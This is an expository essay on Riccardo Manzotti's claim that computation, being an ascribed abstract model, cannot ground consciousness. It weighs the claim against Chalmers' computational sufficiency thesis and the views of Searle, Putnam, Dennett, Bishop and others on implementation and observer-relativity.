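# Riccardo Manzotti's argument that computation cannot ground consciousness

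## The thesis Manzotti attacks: the right computation is enough for a mind

In *The Computational Stance Is Unfit for Consciousness* (2012), the Italian philosopher Riccardo Manzotti argues that computation is only an abstract model that people ascribe to the changing states of a physical thing. He takes consciousness to be a physical phenomenon, though a baffling one, and concludes that such a model cannot underlie it. His case study is the work of David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher who holds that anything performing the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of.

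Manzotti came to the question from engineering. His *CV* lists a degree in electronic engineering (1994) and a doctorate in robotics (2000), both from Genoa, and a philosophy degree in 2004. That year he began teaching psychology at IULM University in Milan, where he has been full professor of theoretical philosophy since 2022. According to The New York Review of Books (2017), he worked on artificial vision before he turned to the nature of experience. He has also spent much of his career among people who want to build conscious machines. In 2002 the Italian research ministry gave him a grant to design an experiment measuring conscious behaviour in a robot, and in 2005 he helped organise a workshop on artificial consciousness in Palermo. He and Antonio Chella edited the collection *Artificial Consciousness*, which nine researchers reviewed jointly in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander,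 Awret and colleagues).

### Experience and computation

In the dispute between Manzotti and Chalmers, "consciousness" means experience, not wakefulness, attention or the ability to report what one has seen. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers counts a creature as conscious when there is something it is like to be it. Someone who wakes up in a smoky room experiences the smell of smoke, while a smoke detector reacts to smoke but presumably experiences nothing.

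Computation is a more precise notion. Alan Turing defined it mathematically in 1936 with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape under fixed rules. Other formalisms followed, among them programming languages, artificial neural networks and cellular automata (grids of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours). All of them describe a computation as a set of states with rules for getting from one to the next, without specifying what the machine is made of.

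*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes weak computationalism, the view that cognitive science has to describe the mind in computational terms, from strong computationalism, the view that the mind is a computational system. The strong version implies substrate-independence, because if only organisation matters, silicon would work as well as neurons. Computationalism about consciousness is the view that performing the right computation is enough for experience.

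Rejecting that view does not rule out conscious machines. A digital system might be conscious because its hardware meets some non-computational condition, a possibility that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) leaves open. So Manzotti can reject the view and still ask "Can we design and build a conscious machine?", which is listed among his research questions on IULM University's page *Riccardo Manzotti*.

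### What Chalmers claims

Chalmers wrote *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* in 1993, and it was widely cited before he published it in 2012. In it he defends two theses. The first, computational explanation, is that computation gives a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour. The second, computational sufficiency, is that the right kind of computational structure suffices for having a mind. Manzotti sets out to challenge the second thesis.

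In the second thesis, Chalmers claims that anything implementing certain computations has a mind because it implements them. He thinks digestion is different. He grants that it implements some computation, as every physical process does, but a stomach does not digest because of that computation, since his desktop computer could implement the same one without digesting anything. His claim about minds does not require the brain to be a computer, resemble a Turing machine, or follow explicit rules.

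Defenders of artificial intelligence had usually supported the thesis with the Turing test. They argued that a computation determines behaviour, and that the right behaviour is enough for a mind. Chalmers thinks this argument is weak, because a giant lookup table, with a canned response to every possible input, might behave perfectly and have no mind. He argues instead from causal organisation, the pattern of which parts of a system affect which others, whatever the parts are made of. A computation specifies such a pattern, and the parts of any system that carries out the computation physically affect one another in that pattern. If a mind depends only on its causal organisation, the right computation is enough for a mind.

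### When a physical system implements a computation

Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. By Chalmers' short definition, a system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

A finite-state automaton, the simplest kind of computation, has lists of internal states, inputs and outputs. For every pair of a state S and an input I, it has a rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) that gives the next state and the output. A physical system implements the automaton if there is a mapping f from the system's states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's under which the system causally follows every rule. That is, whenever the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′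 with f(o′) = O′.

Take a lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Divide time into seconds, with at most one press in each. Leaving outputs aside, the lamp implements a two-state automaton that tracks whether the number of presses so far is even or odd:

- (even, press) → odd
- (odd, press) → even
- (even, no press) → even
- (odd, no press) → odd

The lamp is off at first, and we map "off" to even and "on" to odd. Many physical conditions count as off, since the bulb may be warm or cold, and the mapping treats them all as even. The switch makes all four rules true, so after three presses the lamp is on, which maps to odd, as it should.

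Suppose that nobody touches the button between noon and ten past. The lamp stays dark, and so does the broken lamp next to it. Both match the automaton for those ten minutes, but only the working lamp implements it, because only that lamp would have lit up if somebody had pressed the button. The rules have to hold for every transition in the table, including those that never come up on a given run. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, makes the same point with a videotape of his life. The tape could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could not go through any other sequence. This requirement is also his main answer to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had argued that under a suitable reading almost any object runs almost any program.

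The definition doesn't refer to numbers or to any meaning the lamp's light might have. The four rules would still hold if someone mapped "off" to odd and "on" to even. Chalmers leaves meaning out because he thinks it is too poorly understood to support a theory of computation. He also accepts that one object implements many computations at once, and that people's interests settle which of them they talk about. But he says that whether the object implements a given computation is an objective question about what causes what.

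### Why the states need parts

A state of the lamp automaton is a bare label, and automata of that kind are too easy to implement. Suppose the lamp is replaced by a paper strip on which a stylus marks a dash for each second with a press and a dot for each second without one. Every history of presses then leaves a different strip. If strips with an even number of dashes are mapped to "even" and the rest to "odd", all four rules hold, even for presses that never happen, because one more dash would turn any strip into one of the other kind. The strip only records the presses, so changing the mapping is enough to make the same strip implement an automaton that counts presses in threes or in sevens. With a dial added to stand for different starting states, it implements every automaton that takes those inputs and has no outputs.

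In Chalmers' own example, one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another runs a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also had a record of its inputs and a dial, it would by the definition implement the second as well. If minds depended on automata of this sort, two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life, provided that each carried a video camera and a dial.

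He therefore moves to combinatorial-state automata, whose states are vectors [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component has its own range of values, and the rules determine its next value from the whole previous vector and the inputs. The components might correspond to the squares of a Turing machine's tape or to the neurons of a brain. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must influence one another as the rules require, for every combination of values. The strip of paper does not implement the automaton because its marks do not act on one another.

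A finite automaton of this kind can calculate only what an ordinary finite-state automaton can, but it is much harder to implement. With a thousand components and ten possible values for each, it has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a physical system must meet at least that many conditions to implement it. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets them at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

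Chalmers concedes that the definition still includes some systems he thinks it should exclude, such as one in which every component records the entire previous state of all the components. With three components, though, such a system would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷-fold in a hundred steps, so no one will encounter one in practice. He left correcting the definition for later.

### From organisation to experience

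None of this shows that minds depend on causal organisation. Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the system's causal organisation, such as moving the system, stretching it, or swapping a small part for another that does the same job. Most properties, including flying and digestion, are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane can keep its organisation while on the ground, and a stomach rebuilt piece by piece in metal stops breaking down food. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, because a hurricane needs wind and air. Chalmers thinks belief and perception are organisational invariants, because what makes a state a belief is its role among other states and, to some extent, the environment.

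Chalmers doubts that any role could define the feel of seeing red, so he needs a separate argument for experience. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) gives that argument at length. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.

Chalmers argues that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same fine-grained organisation, would be conscious too. Surgeons could in principle turn the person's brain into the copy by replacing its neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. The person's behaviour would never change, but if the copy experienced nothing, the experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron would end a rich field of experience, and no known fundamental law has a break like that in it. If it faded, there would be a halfway case, whom Chalmers names Joe. At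 a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink, and he complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that Joe's experience never faded.

Searle had imagined the same operation, but in his version the patient is trapped: he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears himself calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that such a thought would have nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

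The fading qualia argument does not rule out the possibility that the copy has experiences of a different kind, such as blue where the original has red. Chalmers addresses this possibility with his dancing qualia argument. If the copy's experiences did differ in this way, there would have to be two systems between the original and the copy that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps could not add up to the change from red to blue. Chalmers imagines installing a silicon version of that tenth in the first system's head as a backup circuit, with a switch between the two circuits. Each flip would change the subject's experience of an apple from red to blue or back. But the organisation is the same in both positions, so the subject would notice nothing and behave as before, even while paying full attention to the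 apple.

Chalmers claims only that denying the principle has worse consequences than people had thought, not that he has proved it. His argument relies on the premise that a rational, attentive being can tell roughly what it is experiencing, and all the evidence for that premise comes from brains made of neurons. Someone who already thinks the material matters can say that judgement matches experience in those brains but not in Joe. That is strange but, as Chalmers allows, arguably not contradictory. He replies that the molecules of an ordinary brain also change constantly, so anyone who gives up the premise can't rule out that their own qualia are changing unnoticed right now. This reply works well against an opponent who thinks any physical detail might matter, but less well against one who has a specific reason for thinking that neurons matter and their exact molecules do not.

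A combinatorial-state automaton can describe the brain by specifying its parts, the states of each part that affect other parts, and how those states depend on one another. Anything that implements this automaton has the brain's causal organisation and so, if the premise holds, the brain's experiences. This argument assumes that each part has only finitely many states that matter. Brains may well use continuous quantities, but they are noisy, and Chalmers thinks it implausible that mental processes depend on the tenth decimal place of such quantities.

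Computation matters in this theory because it specifies causal organisation, and the organisation, physically present in cells or circuits, does the causal work. A printed program that nobody runs has no mind. Chalmers holds that a law connects experience to organisation, not that the two are identical. The replacement arguments establish at best that, given the actual laws of nature, the same organisation comes with the same experience, a position Chalmers calls nonreductive functionalism. In a note added in 2011, he puts the same limit on computational sufficiency: a system with his organisation and no experience is possible in principle, though the laws of our world rule it out. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle could be true even if those laws allowed only neurons and the like to have the organisation that consciousness requires. An opponent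 who shows that experience cannot consist in a computation must therefore still show that no law connects experience to organisation.

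## Computation as a description we ascribe

The argument of Manzotti's 2012 paper comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consciousness is a real physical phenomenon.
2. Whatever makes up a real physical phenomenon must itself be physically real.
3. Computation is only an abstract model that people ascribe to the states and transitions of a physical system.
4. So computation cannot make up consciousness.

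In the paper's abstract, Manzotti states the first and third premises but not the second, which connects them. He spelled out the second eight years later, in an argument about information. *The Ontological Impossibility of Digital Consciousness* (Manzotti and Owcarz, 2020) argues that every real physical phenomenon must have physical underpinnings, and that information therefore cannot underpin, produce or become consciousness.

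Manzotti also needs a reason to think that a model people ascribe is not physically real. People often ascribe models correctly, as when an astronomer ascribes an elliptical orbit to Mars. Manzotti's reason is that computation, like a centre of mass, is an "epistemic shortcut", a notion that simplifies a description without naming a further physical thing.

Chalmers would not accept the opening premise, because he doubts that any wholly physical account can explain experience. The argument therefore applies most directly to people who think experience is both physical and a kind of computation.

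### The computational stance

Manzotti adapts the phrase "computational stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thing credits it with beliefs and desires and expects it to act rationally on them. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of someone who says that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen. Someone who takes the computational stance assumes that an agent receives information through its sensors and processes it. Manzotti thinks this assumption biases much of the discussion in cognitive science, neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

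Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses the Game of Life to explain how stances work. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and turns or stays off otherwise. Someone who applies this rule cell by cell takes the physical stance and never makes a wrong prediction. But some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it in four ticks. Someone who makes predictions in terms of gliders and eaters takes the design stance, which is quicker but riskier, since stray debris can break the objects.

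In principle, one could build a universal Turing machine out of such objects and program it to play chess. An observer who knew which cells stood for which symbols could predict the grid's future by treating it as a computer. If the observer knew the machine was playing chess, they could take the intentional stance and ask what a good player would do next, without working out the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks.

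Dennett's scheme includes the computational stance as a higher form of the design stance, and he does not regard it as a mistake. The observer who sees a computer in the grid makes good predictions because the cells do behave that way. Calling a description a stance does not settle whether it is true.

### What a centre of mass is

Put 1 kg at 0 m on a line and 3 kg at 4 m. Their centre of mass is their average position, weighted by mass:

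(1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) = 3 m

There is nothing at 3 m. Manzotti and Owcarz call the centre of mass an invention for coping with limited powers of calculation, and gravity bears them out. The pull of gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the pull on a body at 10 m is proportional to

1/10² + 3/6² = 0.010 + 0.083 = 0.093

If all 4 kg sat at the centre of mass, 7 m away, the pull would be proportional to

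4/7² = 0.082

The centre-of-mass shortcut gives an answer about an eighth too low. For a body 100 m away the error is less than 0.1%, which is why the shortcut is so useful in astronomy. Manzotti and Owcarz leave the square out of the formula, but this doesn't affect their point that adding up the pull of every particle gives the right answer without using the centre of mass.

The centre of mass gives an exact answer for a different purpose. If someone pushes the 3 kg mass with a force of 8 newtons, the centre of mass accelerates at 8/4 = 2 metres per second squared, whether the two masses are loose or joined by a rod or a spring.

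This helps clarify a disagreement that Dennett reports about centres of gravity, which coincide with centres of mass wherever gravity is uniform. Peter Smith thought them useful but strictly false, because the Earth and the Moon do not attract each other as two points. Fred Dretske was a realist about them, because the forces on all the parts of the Moon add up to a single force acting through a point. Smith had in mind the size of the pull, which is only approximated by treating each body as a point, whereas Dretske had in mind the sum of the forces, which is exact.

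A centre of mass is causally redundant, because the forces on the individual bodies already determine how they move. Yet it appears in an exact law, which relates the total force on a set of bodies to the motion of their centre of mass. Chalmers claims only that a law connects experience to causal organisation, and there could be such a law even if computation were as redundant as a centre of mass.

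Another problem with the comparison is that nobody ascribes a centre of mass. If someone measures from the body at 10 m instead, the masses are at −10 and −6, and their centre is at (−10 − 18)/4 = −7, the same place as before. People do choose which objects to average over. Dennett invents his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Nobody has any use for it, but its location depends on the socks, not on him.

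The value of money is observer-relative, meaning that it exists only relative to the people who use it. If everyone stopped accepting a banknote, it would be worthless, though the paper would be the same as before. In an earlier paper, *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) compare information to "a center of mass or a meridian", as if these were the same sort of fiction. But people had to agree on which meridian would count as zero, while the location of a centre of mass doesn't depend on any agreement.

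Manzotti has a powerful argument if computation is observer-relative, because whether a machine was in pain would then depend on how somebody chose to interpret it, and pain does not seem to depend on interpretation. If computation is only redundant, then whether a machine implements a given computation is a fact about the machine, and Manzotti needs another reason why experience could not depend on that fact. His word "ascription" suggests that computation is observer-relative, but his example of the centre of mass illustrates only redundancy. John Searle argued directly that computation is observer-relative.

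### How real a pattern can be

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, but he did not mean that beliefs are unreal. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, he calls a centre of gravity "a theorist's fiction", though one with a well-defined role in physics. But in *Real Patterns*, he suggests that centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they are good abstract objects that help people represent real forces.

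He then proposes a test for real patterns. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows, each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, with some of the dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If stating the pattern and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits, the pattern is real, "whether or not anyone can concoct" the shorter description. As more dots are flipped, the list of exceptions grows, until describing the picture this way takes as many bits as listing every dot.

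By this test, the computation in the chess-playing grid is real, and it would have been there even if nobody had looked for it. Dennett also thinks that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means finding a causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its lettering does.

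Manzotti's argument assumes that whatever makes up a physical phenomenon must be physically real, but it is hard to define "physically real" in a way that excludes computation without excluding much else. On a strict reading, a thing is physically real only if it adds something to the particles and forces. This excludes computation, but it also excludes a hurricane, which is a pattern in moving air. On a looser reading, patterns in physical things count as physically real, which includes both hurricanes and the computation in a working computer.

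Manzotti later took the strict reading and accepted its consequences. In *Conscious Machines*, Manzotti and Chella (2020) consider an electronic gate whose causal properties are all on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Installing the gate in a "conscious machine" would not change any of them. They think the same is true of any larger part of the machine, and of the whole machine, because its components already have all the causal powers there are. They admit that this reasoning rules out conscious brains too, and call that a reasonable conclusion. But then the reasoning counts equally against the view that experience is a biological process in the brain, so it is not an objection to computation in particular.

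Dennett's realism doesn't help Chalmers much either. Two people can bet on the same data using different patterns, each treating as noise what the other treats as signal, and both can make money. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. He imagines two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, because they disagree about which of its actions are errors. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

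That may be acceptable for beliefs, but if experience depended on which Turing machine the device was, there might be no answer to whether it was in pain. Chalmers can avoid this result because his definition does not allow for errors. If an interpreter has to dismiss some of the device's actions as mistakes, the device does not strictly implement the automaton the interpreter has in mind.

### Ropes, waterfalls and switches

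Manzotti claims that describing a thing as a computer adds nothing to it. He and Chella give the example of the quipu, a bunch of knotted ropes. They argue that the ropes are still just ropes if Inca accountants start using them for arithmetic, and ask why an electronic switch should be any different because it is part of a complicated network in somebody's phone.

The example shows that using an object, or giving it a meaning, does not change it physically. Chalmers can agree, since his definition of implementation involves neither use nor meaning. The ropes alone never did any arithmetic by that definition, because the knots do not act on one another. The accountant did the sums using the ropes, and changed physically in learning how.

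A phone's switches act on one another, and would do so even if nobody looked at the screen. In this respect a phone differs from a quipu. Being in the phone doesn't change any single switch, but Chalmers' claim is about the network, which does differ from a box of loose switches.

Manzotti and Chella also point out that people can describe any physical system in computational terms, including a star, a waterfall and a swarm of bees, and that the description does not change the system. That is true of any description. Weighing an object does not usually change it either, but its mass is not merely ascribed. Calculating how a waterfall will flow is also different from saying that the waterfall performs a calculation. Chalmers accepts that a waterfall implements some computation. To refute him, one would have to show that it implements the computations he thinks are enough for a mind, not just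 that it has some computational description.

### The organisation behind the description

The strongest reply to Manzotti is compatible with his claim that computation is an abstract description. Chalmers can accept that claim because, in his theory, consciousness arises from physical organisation, and the computation only specifies that organisation.

Chalmers had used this reply against Searle, who argued that programs are purely syntactic and so cannot suffice for a mind. Chalmers answered that a program is syntactic, but its implementation is a physical system in which circuits and voltages causally affect one another, much as neurons do. The same answer works against Manzotti, because his premise about ascription is true of the program, while Chalmers' thesis is about the running machine.

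Manzotti and Chella come close to conceding this. They say software does not exist inside a computer, which contains only tiny transistors acting as switches. But they also say software lets people rearrange a processor to follow "a desired causal pattern". If so, the processor really does follow the pattern, and Chalmers needs only a pattern of that kind.

Ma and Kanai (2026) defend a more recent version of the reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They separate interpretation, an observer's labelling of a system, from implementation, a fact about how the system is organised. Engineers decide by convention that a certain voltage in a transistor counts as "1", but whether that voltage opens a gate or changes what the rest of the circuit does next doesn't depend on the convention. Ma and Kanai require any computational property relevant to consciousness to survive relabelling,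 as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the axes of the graph.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) disagree with philosophers who locate computation in physical mechanisms. They reply that someone still has to decide what counts as a state, where the system ends and how its states map onto those of the computation, and that the physical facts alone do not settle these choices. They also support Alexander Lerchner's recent charge of an "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating a computational description as if it were an intrinsic physical process. Lerchner's charge is close to what Manzotti argued in 2012.

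We do have to make these choices, but the facts then determine the answer. For example, we choose which masses to include when we calculate a centre of mass, but those masses determine where it is. A stronger form of the objection is that a brain has many causal organisations, at many levels of detail, and a theory of experience has to say which of them matters. Chalmers picks a level fine enough to determine what causes behaviour, which he takes to be the level of neurons or higher in the brain. His theory needs to explain why experience should depend on that level rather than another.

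Part of the dispute is about the word "computation". Ma and Kanai accept that their view may need another name if people reserve the word for symbols with an outside interpreter. If Manzotti used the word that way, nobody would need to dispute that computation is only ascribed, but he would still have to show that causal organisation is not enough for experience.

He comes nearest to doing so in the 2018 paper with Chella, which objects to functionalism, the view that a mind is a set of functional relations. Manzotti and Chella say that functionalism can never account for consciousness because it leaves out what a system is made of. It would describe neurons and electronic switches in the same way, and a conscious system in the same way as an unconscious one. But this assumes that two systems with the same organisation could differ in whether they are conscious, which is the point in dispute.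 Chalmers' neuron-replacement argument is meant to show that they could not.

### Where Manzotti must break with the replacement argument

A critic of the argument in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons could reply that no chip could do a neuron's job, or that experience would fade without the person noticing. Neither reply fits Manzotti's views, because in 2020 he and Chella rejected as "neural chauvinism" the idea that biological neurons have special powers. If neurons are not special, it is hard to see why replacing them with equivalent chips would make experience fade.

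His later work suggests that he would agree that experience survives the operation but disagree about why. Manzotti and Jeschke (2016), in *A Causal Foundation for Consciousness in Biological and Artificial Agents*, describe experience as the external world, carved out by causal interaction, rather than a by-product of processes inside the agent. In 2018 Manzotti and Chella proposed that the experience of a yellow banana is the banana itself. On this view Joe, the patient at the basketball game, goes on experiencing bright red because the uniforms are still red and his body still interacts with them in the same way. The surgeons have preserved the organisation of his brain, but they have also left his surroundings and his past unchanged. So Manzotti can accept that experience survives every replacement without concluding that the organisation in the head is enough to produce it.

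Chalmers could answer by changing the surroundings as well. If a device fed Joe's sensory nerves the signals that the game would have produced, and someone then cleared the court, Joe would notice nothing. Manzotti could reply with his account of dreams and hallucinations. Manzotti and Chella say that these too consist of external objects, which the person met in the past and which still have effects through the brain. On that account, Joe's experience of red could consist of red things he has seen before.

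A harder case is a machine built from scratch that happens to have exactly Joe's organisation but has never had contact with anything red. Like Joe, it would judge that it was seeing bright red uniforms. Chalmers would say that it has Joe's experience. On Manzotti's view, there is no red object, present or past, that its experience could be identical with. Manzotti would then have to say that a rational, attentive being can be completely wrong about what it is experiencing, which is what Chalmers finds so hard to believe about Joe.

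## Does computation depend on an observer? Searle, Putnam and the replies

The American philosopher John Searle made two separate arguments against computational theories of the mind. Manzotti's argument resembles the later one.

### From the Chinese Room to the wall

In 1980 Searle published the Chinese Room argument. He imagines that he knows no Chinese and is in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching symbols with one another (quoted in MIT course notes). By following the rules, he answers questions people pass in as well as a native speaker would, but he still doesn't understand a word. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Defenders of computation usually reply that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands.

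Both sides of that dispute assume that the room really runs a program. Ten years later, Searle questioned this in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He compared computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because they have to have a certain physical effect. A computer could be made of pigeons if they pecked in the right order. According to Searle, this is because we define computers by the 0s and 1s we assign to their states, so we can make one from anything whose states allow that assignment.

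He saw two bad consequences. The first is that everything computes. He said the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation, one that required causal relations between program states, could probably block this result. The second is that a physical state is a computational state only relative to someone who assigns it that role, and he thought no definition could remove this consequence. Objects in nature might have the shape of chairs, but they would not function as chairs until somebody used or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, a pattern in Searle's brain might match the text editor vi, but it would not be a computation until somebody interpreted it as one.

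Manzotti's premise that computation is only ascribed is close to this later argument, and neither depends on claims about understanding. Searle also says that a running program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, and Manzotti uses the centre of mass to illustrate the same redundancy. Searle gives a further reason, which is that the 0s and 1s do nothing because they exist only relative to an observer. If he is right, this supplies the observer-relativity that Manzotti's example lacks.

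But Searle's concession about vi gives Chalmers most of what he needs. If the pattern is in the brain whether or not anyone interprets it, Chalmers can give up the word "computation" and say that the pattern is enough for a mind. Searle then needs another reason to deny this, and he offered one in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Cocaine interferes with the brain's reabsorption of a neurotransmitter. Searle argued that someone could arrange beer cans to match the brain's synapses and bombard them with ping-pong balls to match the drug's effect, but no neurobiologist would believe that the cans felt high. His example relies on how absurd the idea seems, while Chalmers' neuron-replacement argument supports the opposite conclusion. Neither argument depends on whether anyone interprets the system.

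### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam did more than anyone in the 1960s to establish the view that mental states are computational states, but by 1988 he had rejected it. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers reconstructs the proof with a rock as the example.

Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because changing radiation and gravity keep acting on it. Suppose it passes through states p1, p2, p3 and p4 in four successive minutes. One automaton has two rules, A → B and B → A. If we call p1 and p3 "A", and p2 and p4 "B", the rock has gone through A-B-A-B, as the rules require. Another automaton has the rules A → B, B → C and C → C. If we call p1 "A", p2 "B", and both p3 and p4 "C", the rock has run that one too, in the same four minutes. Since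 no state occurs twice, neither automaton requires two labels for the same state.

By Putnam's argument, if the right computation were enough for a mind, every rock would have a mind. Some critics object that "p1 or p3" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers does not use this objection, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He objects instead that the labels only record what happened. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have gone from p1 into a state that has no label. Putnam does argue that p1 determined p2, but only given everything that acted on the rock during that minute. Also, if the automaton has states that did not come up in those four minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rules for them.

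Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock that ticks from 1 to 4 regardless of outside conditions, and a dial that stays where it is set. An automaton has the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. If we label the four ticks A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1 and C, D, C, D when it is at 2, all four rules hold reliably, even if nobody ever turns the dial to 2. An object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs.

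Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to be minds. His conditions are that a system would respond correctly even to inputs it never receives, and that its parts act on one another. The clock and the dial are ruled out because they do not act on each other. Putnam's labels and Searle's wall example give no reason to think that a rock or a wall meets these conditions.

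### Do unused possibilities matter?

Mark Bishop thinks that Chalmers has made experience depend on things that never happen. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop imagines a robot whose program meets all of Chalmers' conditions and which, by assumption, experiences bright red as it looks at a stationary red square. Wherever the program could branch depending on what the robot sees, it takes the branch for red. Bishop then deletes the unused branches one by one until only a fixed sequence of steps is left, of the sort that Putnam could find in a rock. At every stage the robot goes through the same states and reports the same red. If the final robot experiences nothing, then deleting instructions that the robot was not using must have changed its experience at some point.

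Chalmers replied, in discussion with Bishop, that the final robot is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answered that a broken link between the first robot's camera and its image store would also make that robot report red whatever was in front of it, and that this could not affect its experience. But the broken link leaves the processing after the image store intact, so a different stored image would still change the first robot's report, whereas it would not change the clockwork robot's.

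Bishop's robot also differs from Joe, whose neurons surgeons replace with chips. Joe keeps all his powers of judgement, so if his experience faded, he would be a rational being who was badly wrong about his own experience. The robot loses its powers of judgement branch by branch, and Chalmers can say that its experience fades along with them. He still has to accept that idle circuitry can affect what a robot is experiencing now. This is odd, but idle circuitry, unlike a label, is a physical part of the robot.

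### One gate, two functions

A system can meet all of Chalmers' conditions and still be interpreted as performing more than one computation. For example, an electronic gate might output a high voltage (5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and a low voltage (0 volts) otherwise.

| Input a | Input b | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
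| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both readings are correct for every possible input, so knowing what the gate would have done in other circumstances does not help us choose between them. Bishop and Nasuto, who credit the example to Spencer and colleagues, conclude that what a system computes always depends partly on an observer's mapping, though they accept that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings.

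Chalmers can accept both readings of the gate. AND and OR are the same pattern under different labels, since in each, one of the two values comes out only when both inputs have it. Swapping the labels throughout a computer would turn every AND into an OR, but it would not change any voltage or how the parts affect one another. If experience depends on those effects, the swap cannot change it. The gate is a problem only for someone who thinks experience depends on which logical function a system computes or on what its symbols stand for.

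The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini builds a similar answer into his mechanistic account of computation, in which a computing mechanism consists of processors that manipulate strings of digits. The digits are physical states, such as voltages, that need not represent anything. Two states count as the same digit if the processors treat them the same way. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, defends this account against Mark Sprevak, who had used the gate to argue that computation requires representation. Dewhurst agrees that nothing in the gate makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but he argues that the voltages and the way the gate processes them are enough to specify its computation.

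He adapts Dennett's example of a vending machine that takes both American quarters and Panamanian coins of the same size and weight. The machine works the same way in either country, but what its internal state represents depends on which country it is in.

Dewhurst's answer implies that two machines with the same internal structure perform the same computation, even if people use one to play chess and the other to predict share prices. It also implies that two machines perform different computations if they give the same answers by different internal means. Sprevak objected that computer scientists do not talk this way. For a theory of experience, though, these consequences seem acceptable, since it would be strange if a machine's pain depended on what its owner used it for.

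### Which states to group together

Renaming states is harmless, but grouping them differently can change the pattern. Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each at 0, 1 or 2 volts. The output is 2 if both inputs are 2, 0 if exactly one input is 0, and 1 otherwise. If we count 0 and 1 as the same digit, the device is an AND gate, because the output is 2 only when both inputs are 2. If we instead count 1 and 2 as the same digit, the device tests whether its inputs match, because the output is 0 exactly when they differ. Renaming the digits can't turn one of these gates into the other.

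Both descriptions are true of the device, whoever looks at it. But a theory that ties experience to causal organisation needs a criterion for which grouping matters. Under Piccinini's rule, the three voltages are three different digits because the device responds differently to each. In a brain, hardly any two states have exactly the same effects, so the rule would need to tolerate small differences, and someone would have to justify how much.

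Ma and Kanai (June 2026) try to say which of these choices are up to the observer. They grant that names are, and they think Searle's objection defeats any theory that bases experience on the symbols people assign to a system. Scientists also have to choose where the system ends, which variables to measure and how to intervene on them. Unlike names, these choices can be wrong, because they lead to predictions that may fail. For instance, a magnetic pulse that disturbs part of the cortex may not have the predicted effect.

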